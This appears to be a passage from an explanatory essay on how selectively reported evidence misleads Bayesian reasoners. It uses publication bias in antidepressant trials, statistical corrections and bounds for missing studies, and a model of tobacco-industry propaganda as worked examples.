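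Suppose eleven sources say a claim is true, ten say it is false, and the reader starts at even odds. If each source is independently right 90% of the time, ten on each side cancel and the extra source makes the odds 9 to 1. If all the sources in a camp repeat one editor's decision, the odds stay even. With thirteen sources against ten, the odds are 729 to 1 if the sources are independent and still even if each camp repeats its editor. The reader's conclusion depends almost entirely on how the sources in each camp influence one another.

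Other readers asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof, which the case lacks. The writer accepted that approximate updating is feasible in a network whose probabilities all stay away from 0 and 1, but argued that it is hard to tell when to switch between two mutually exclusive world views.

Critics also pointed out that readers can compare the camps' coverage with the proposed law, court ruling or scientific paper it describes. Each comparison directly tests how a source selects its facts, so it also helps the reader model that source's other reports. This works less well when the underlying documents are secret.

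### What people infer from silence

The models in the earlier sections assume that the reasoner thinks carefully about the adversary. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests whether people do. In the experiment, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. If receivers were fully sceptical, senders would gain nothing by hiding bad news, so they would disclose it.

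Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failing to act on what they knew.

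This combination is bad for the reasoner, because the adversaries had the better model of the other side. It also means a buyer can't safely predict a seller's behaviour by assuming that everyone reasons perfectly. If most buyers are too trusting, a seller can profit by hiding much more than it would in equilibrium.

Feedback can replace much of this reasoning. Suppose sellers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and always have evidence of their value, but buyers at first infer nothing from silence. If buyers learn the silent sellers' true values after each round and lower their estimate to the average, almost all sellers eventually disclose their evidence, without anyone having to reason it through. The estimate starts at 0.5, halves each round and is below 0.02 after five rounds.

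Feedback also corrects excessive suspicion. Suppose instead that half of the sellers have no evidence, and buyers assume that every silent seller has a value of 0. Sellers with evidence then all disclose it, so only those without evidence stay silent, and their average value is 0.5. When buyers learn this and raise their estimate to 0.5, some sellers start to hide bad news, and the average for silent sellers falls to 0.417. One more round brings it to 0.414, the equilibrium value from the earlier example. Buyers reach this estimate without knowing what sellers want or how many have evidence.

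However, this requires buyers to learn the true values of enough silent sellers to estimate an average. Feedback that only covers sellers who disclosed wouldn't help. Someone who buys a used car eventually finds out what the seller left out, while a reader may never learn which stories a newspaper decided not to print. Sellers may also change their behaviour between rounds for reasons unrelated to the buyers.

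### Evidence that would settle the question

To find out whether modelling works, researchers would need cases where they can see all the data, including what was withheld. They could give real datasets to people paid to persuade and let them choose what to show. Before seeing any reports, the modellers would write down how likely each report is under each hypothesis.

A model of an adversary can be somewhat wrong and still lead a reasoner to the truth. By Berk's theorem, a reasoner comparing two hypotheses over a long series of independent reports learns the truth if the actual reports are closer, in KL divergence, to what the model predicts under the true hypothesis than to what it predicts under the false one. In the example with the 2/3 coin, a buyer who assumes that each report is the best of three tosses learns the truth, because the divergences are 0.07 bits under the true hypothesis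 and 0.14 under the false one. A buyer who assumes the best of four settles on the false hypothesis, because the divergences are 0.22 and 0.04 bits. Researchers could estimate the same two divergences for models of real adversaries.

The study would also have to include honest senders, since otherwise the most suspicious model might score best. It would also need adversaries whose behaviour wasn't used to build the model, including some who know how the modellers reason. Modelling would be worthwhile if, even with these new adversaries, its posteriors were usually closer to the clean ones than those from face-value updating and the cautious bounds. If the advantage disappeared whenever the adversary changed, the reasoner would do better to rely on limits to the adversary's power.

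## How strongly evidence is selected in practice

A limit on the adversary helps only if the selection it still allows leaves some of the evidence intact. To measure how strong selection is in practice, researchers need cases where the hidden evidence later came to light.

### The antidepressant trials

The best-known case concerns antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and report the results using methods it chose in advance. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched the medical journals for each trial.

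The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and 37 of these were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and only 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read every published paper would have seen 48 of 51 trials (94%) reported as positive. Nine of the 11 misleading papers left out the result the company had named in advance as the main one, and the other two gave a better result more prominence.

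The effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation among patients. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The published trials had an effect size of 0.37 in the FDA's data, so about 0.06 of the increase came from leaving out unpublished trials and about 0.04 from how the journal papers reported the published ones.

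These drugs do have some benefit, though selection exaggerated it. Even the unpublished trials had an effect size of 0.15. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* combined 522 published and unpublished trials and found that all 21 drugs did better than placebo, mostly by a modest amount.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The ratios in the table are calculated from the counts.

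| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive trials that appeared | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials that appeared as not positive | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Other trials that appeared as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials that never appeared | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Filter ratio, counting every trial that appeared | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Filter ratio, counting only accurate reports | 11.7 | 2.1 |
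| Effect size, FDA | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The improvement followed several rule changes. Leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to make results public. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major role, though they add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own.

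The averages hide large differences between drugs. For two of the four newer drugs, the journals matched the FDA's record. For vilazodone, the journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones, so the filter ratio was infinite. The drug's effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals.

### Comparing the trials with the coin

An adversary would produce a filter ratio of 2.5 by hiding 60% of the tails. This exceeds the threshold of 2, at which a reasoner who takes the evidence at face value stops learning about the 1/3 coin. For the newer drugs, the ratio is just below the threshold if all published trials count, and just above it if only accurate reports count.

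The threshold is higher when the hypotheses are further apart. Suppose a drug is either useless, with one trial in 40 positive by chance, or as good as the older antidepressants, with 51% of trials positive. If it is useless, an adversary who only hides trials needs a filter ratio of about 9 before a face-value reader starts to favour the wrong hypothesis. At a ratio of 2.5, only about 6% of the published trials would be positive, and the reader would correctly conclude that the drug is useless.

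The misleading papers make a positive paper much weaker evidence that a drug works. If the negative trials of a useless drug were handled like those of the older antidepressants, about 80% of its published trials would look positive. At face value, a positive paper provides 4.4 bits of evidence, because 51% of the antidepressant trials were positive, about 20 times the one in 40 expected for a useless drug. Its correct value is only 0.24 bits, because 94% of the published antidepressant trials looked positive, which is not much more than 80%. A useless drug's failed trials might be harder to present as successes, but we can't tell from these counts because the FDA approved all 16 drugs.

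### Estimating selection from the published record

Most fields have no regulator with a complete record, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate selection from published studies. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) uses replications, which repeat an experiment on new people from the same population.

Suppose that each replication is as large as the original experiment. Without selection, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication would be exactly as common as the reverse. Publication changes this balance, because it depends on the original result and not on the replication. For any two results a and b,

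frequency of (b, then a) / frequency of (a, then b) = chance of publishing b / chance of publishing a

If 30 pairs go from significant to insignificant for every pair that goes the other way, a significant result is 30 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. The method gives only this ratio, not the number of missing studies. The ratio is enough to correct the estimates, because halving every study's chance of publication would leave the mix of published results unchanged.

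Andrews and Kasy applied the method to 18 laboratory experiments in economics and estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. At a ratio of 30, a field that studied only effects that don't exist would still have significant results in about 61% of its published studies. After correction, the 95% intervals of 12 of the 18 experiments included zero, compared with two before. The estimated ratio is uncertain because there were so few experiments, and it also reflects the replicators' decision to repeat each paper's most important significant finding.

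In psychology, results significant at the 5% level were over 100 times as likely to be published as results that missed the 10% level. Minimum wage studies had no replications, so Andrews and Kasy compared precise studies with imprecise ones, assuming both kinds measure the same range of effects. Studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those with insignificant results. Correcting for this cut the average estimated effect by more than half, from 0.041 to 0.018.

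### Bounding the bias without estimating selection

A reader who can't estimate the selection can ask how much harm it could have done. John Copas and Dan Jackson published a bound in 2004 that needs only the share p of all studies that appeared. If every study has the same standard error, the worst selection publishes the highest results and hides the rest. The bias is then the average of the top share p of a bell curve, measured in standard errors. If 60% of the studies appeared, this is 0.64 standard errors. When standard errors differ, the bound is

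bias ≤ (sum of 1/σ) / (sum of 1/σ²) × φ(z)/p

where σ is each published study's standard error (including any real variation between studies), φ is the height of the bell curve, and z is the point with a share p of the curve below it.

*Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias on the summary receiver operating characteristic* (Zhou, Huang and Hattori, 2024) revisits Copas and Jackson's example of 14 trials of a steroid treatment intended to help premature babies survive. The trials showed a clear benefit, but in the worst case, nine unpublished trials would be enough for the 95% interval to include no benefit. The paper also extends this worst-case analysis to studies of how accurately a medical test detects disease.

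The antidepressant trials allow a rough check of the bound. If each trial had 150 patients, split evenly between drug and placebo, and the true effect was the same in every trial, the bound on the bias from publishing only 51 of 74 trials is about 0.08. Omitting the unpublished trials raised the effect size by about 0.06, which is within the bound. The total increase of 0.10 exceeds the bound because the bound assumes that the published results are accurate.

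The bound also assumes that larger studies are at least as likely to be published as smaller ones. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when publication depends on statistical significance, and develops a bound for such cases. Suppose a drug is slightly harmful and the company publishes only trials that show a significant benefit. Results vary more in small trials, so small trials are more likely than large ones to show a significant benefit by chance and be published. The assumption therefore fails when the drug is harmful, which is when readers most need a reliable bound.

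In 2020, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele asked instead how strongly publication would have to favour significant positive results to explain the whole effect. Their method gives extra weight to each study without such a result, to stand in for similar studies that were never published. Suppose that 40 significant positive studies have an average effect of 0.4 and that 10 other studies, equally precise, have an average of -0.1. The overall average reaches zero when each of the 10 counts 16 times, since 16 × 10 × 0.1 = 40 × 0.4. Publication would therefore have to favour significant positive results by a factor of 16 to explain the whole effect. If the 10 studies averaged 0.1, no factor could explain it all, because even an infinite one would leave an average of 0.1.

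*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* applies this infinite factor to 13 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others), which had found larger effects than replications across many laboratories. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, which applies the method to research on how babies respond to speech, notes that it doesn't estimate how severe the selection actually was, so readers still have to judge whether a factor of 16 is plausible. The estimates for economics and psychology experiments would suggest it is, despite the lower estimate for the minimum wage.

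*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to simulate biased literatures. It applies no selection to the replications, on the grounds that researchers report them whatever they find.

### A propagandist who shares only genuine studies

In 1953, after research linked smoking to cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to respond with their own research. They set up a committee that promoted independent studies favourable to the industry and funded other studies. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model to test whether this strategy could work on people who update by Bayes' rule.

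The scientists in the model compare two actions, such as two treatments. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it a fixed number of times, then all the scientists update on their own results, if any, and on those of the scientists they are in contact with. Policymakers start out sceptical of B, do no research and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every study and shows the policymakers only those in which B did badly. The policymakers take the evidence from both sources at face value.

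In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became almost certain of A, even though nobody had faked or suppressed any studies.

The result depends strongly on the size of the studies. In this worked example, B succeeds 55% of the time, the alternative hypothesis is that it succeeds 45% of the time, and 20 scientists all test B. If each study has 10 trials, 26% of the studies make B look worse than A. By passing these on, the propagandist gives the policymaker an average of 4.6 bits of evidence per round against the truth. Each scientist the policymaker listens to provides an average of 0.29 bits in favour of the truth, so the policymaker has to hear from at least 16 of the 20 to move towards it. If each study has 100 trials, hearing from two scientists is enough. With 1,000 trials, only about one study in 1,500 favours A, so the propagandist has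 almost nothing to pass on.

Adding scientists can leave a policymaker worse informed. A policymaker who listens to 10 scientists gains 0.6 bits per round if there are no others, but loses 1.7 bits per round if there are 20 in total, because the extra scientists add to the misleading studies the propagandist can find. Weatherall and colleagues found that adding scientists often had this effect, but not always, because the number of scientists also affects how quickly they reach agreement.

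In a second version, the propagandist pays for new studies and publishes only the favourable ones. The best strategy is then to make each study as small as possible. A single study with 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B. But 1,000 studies with one trial each would produce about 450 failures, and publishing only those would give readers who take them at face value 130 bits of evidence against B.

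The policymakers in the model never suspect the propagandist, even when they receive the same study twice and count it both times. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist, but the overall pattern remained. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could allow for filtering when they update, but warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave people permanently divided. They acknowledge that a model can't prove that propaganda delayed action on smoking, though they think it strengthens the historical evidence.

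### Deliberate and unplanned selection

Evidence can be heavily selected without anyone trying to mislead. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing antidepressant trials or journals had turned them down. Researchers may leave a dull result unsubmitted because they expect editors to reject it.

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random. In the example with 10 trials per study, a balanced pair provides on average about 0.15 bits of evidence for the truth, compared with 0.58 for a random pair.

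The motive behind a selection rule makes no difference to the update if the reasoner knows the rule, but it matters for predicting the next case. Researchers don't change which results they leave unpublished when readers learn to correct for the omission, whereas an adversary can change the selection rule in response. Andrews and Kasy point out that their corrections take the publication rule as given and would have to change if journals adopted a stricter threshold.

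Suppose a reader has learned from past cases that adversaries hide half of the tails, and corrects for exactly that. If the adversary hides three quarters of the tails of the 1/3 coin, the reader drifts towards the wrong coin by about 0.01 bits per shown toss. If the adversary hides nine tenths, the drift is 0.34 bits per shown toss. A reader who allows for any filter ratio up to 2 would also be wrong about the coin in both cases.

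An adversary can also do more harm than unplanned selection while staying within a known bound. The attacks in the earlier poisoning experiments reversed conclusions by deleting a few well-chosen records, whereas in ordinary publication bias nobody works out which omissions would do the most damage. Past data on how many studies go missing are therefore weak evidence of what an adversary could achieve by hiding the same number.

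Mathur and VanderWeele's method has a similar weakness, because it treats the published studies without a significant positive result as typical of the missing ones. In the example with 10 such studies, suppose five have an average effect of 0.1 and the other five average -0.3. An adversary who hides the second five raises the worst-case estimate from -0.1 to 0.1. The method then leads to the conclusion that no amount of selection could explain the effect.

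Some strategies don't require hiding any evidence. Weatherall and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give favourable results. For example, studies of a class of heart drugs found that they reduced irregular heartbeats, but later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. The companies had funded the first kind of study and not the second. Checking that the earlier studies were reported accurately and that none were missing would not have revealed that the drugs increased deaths.
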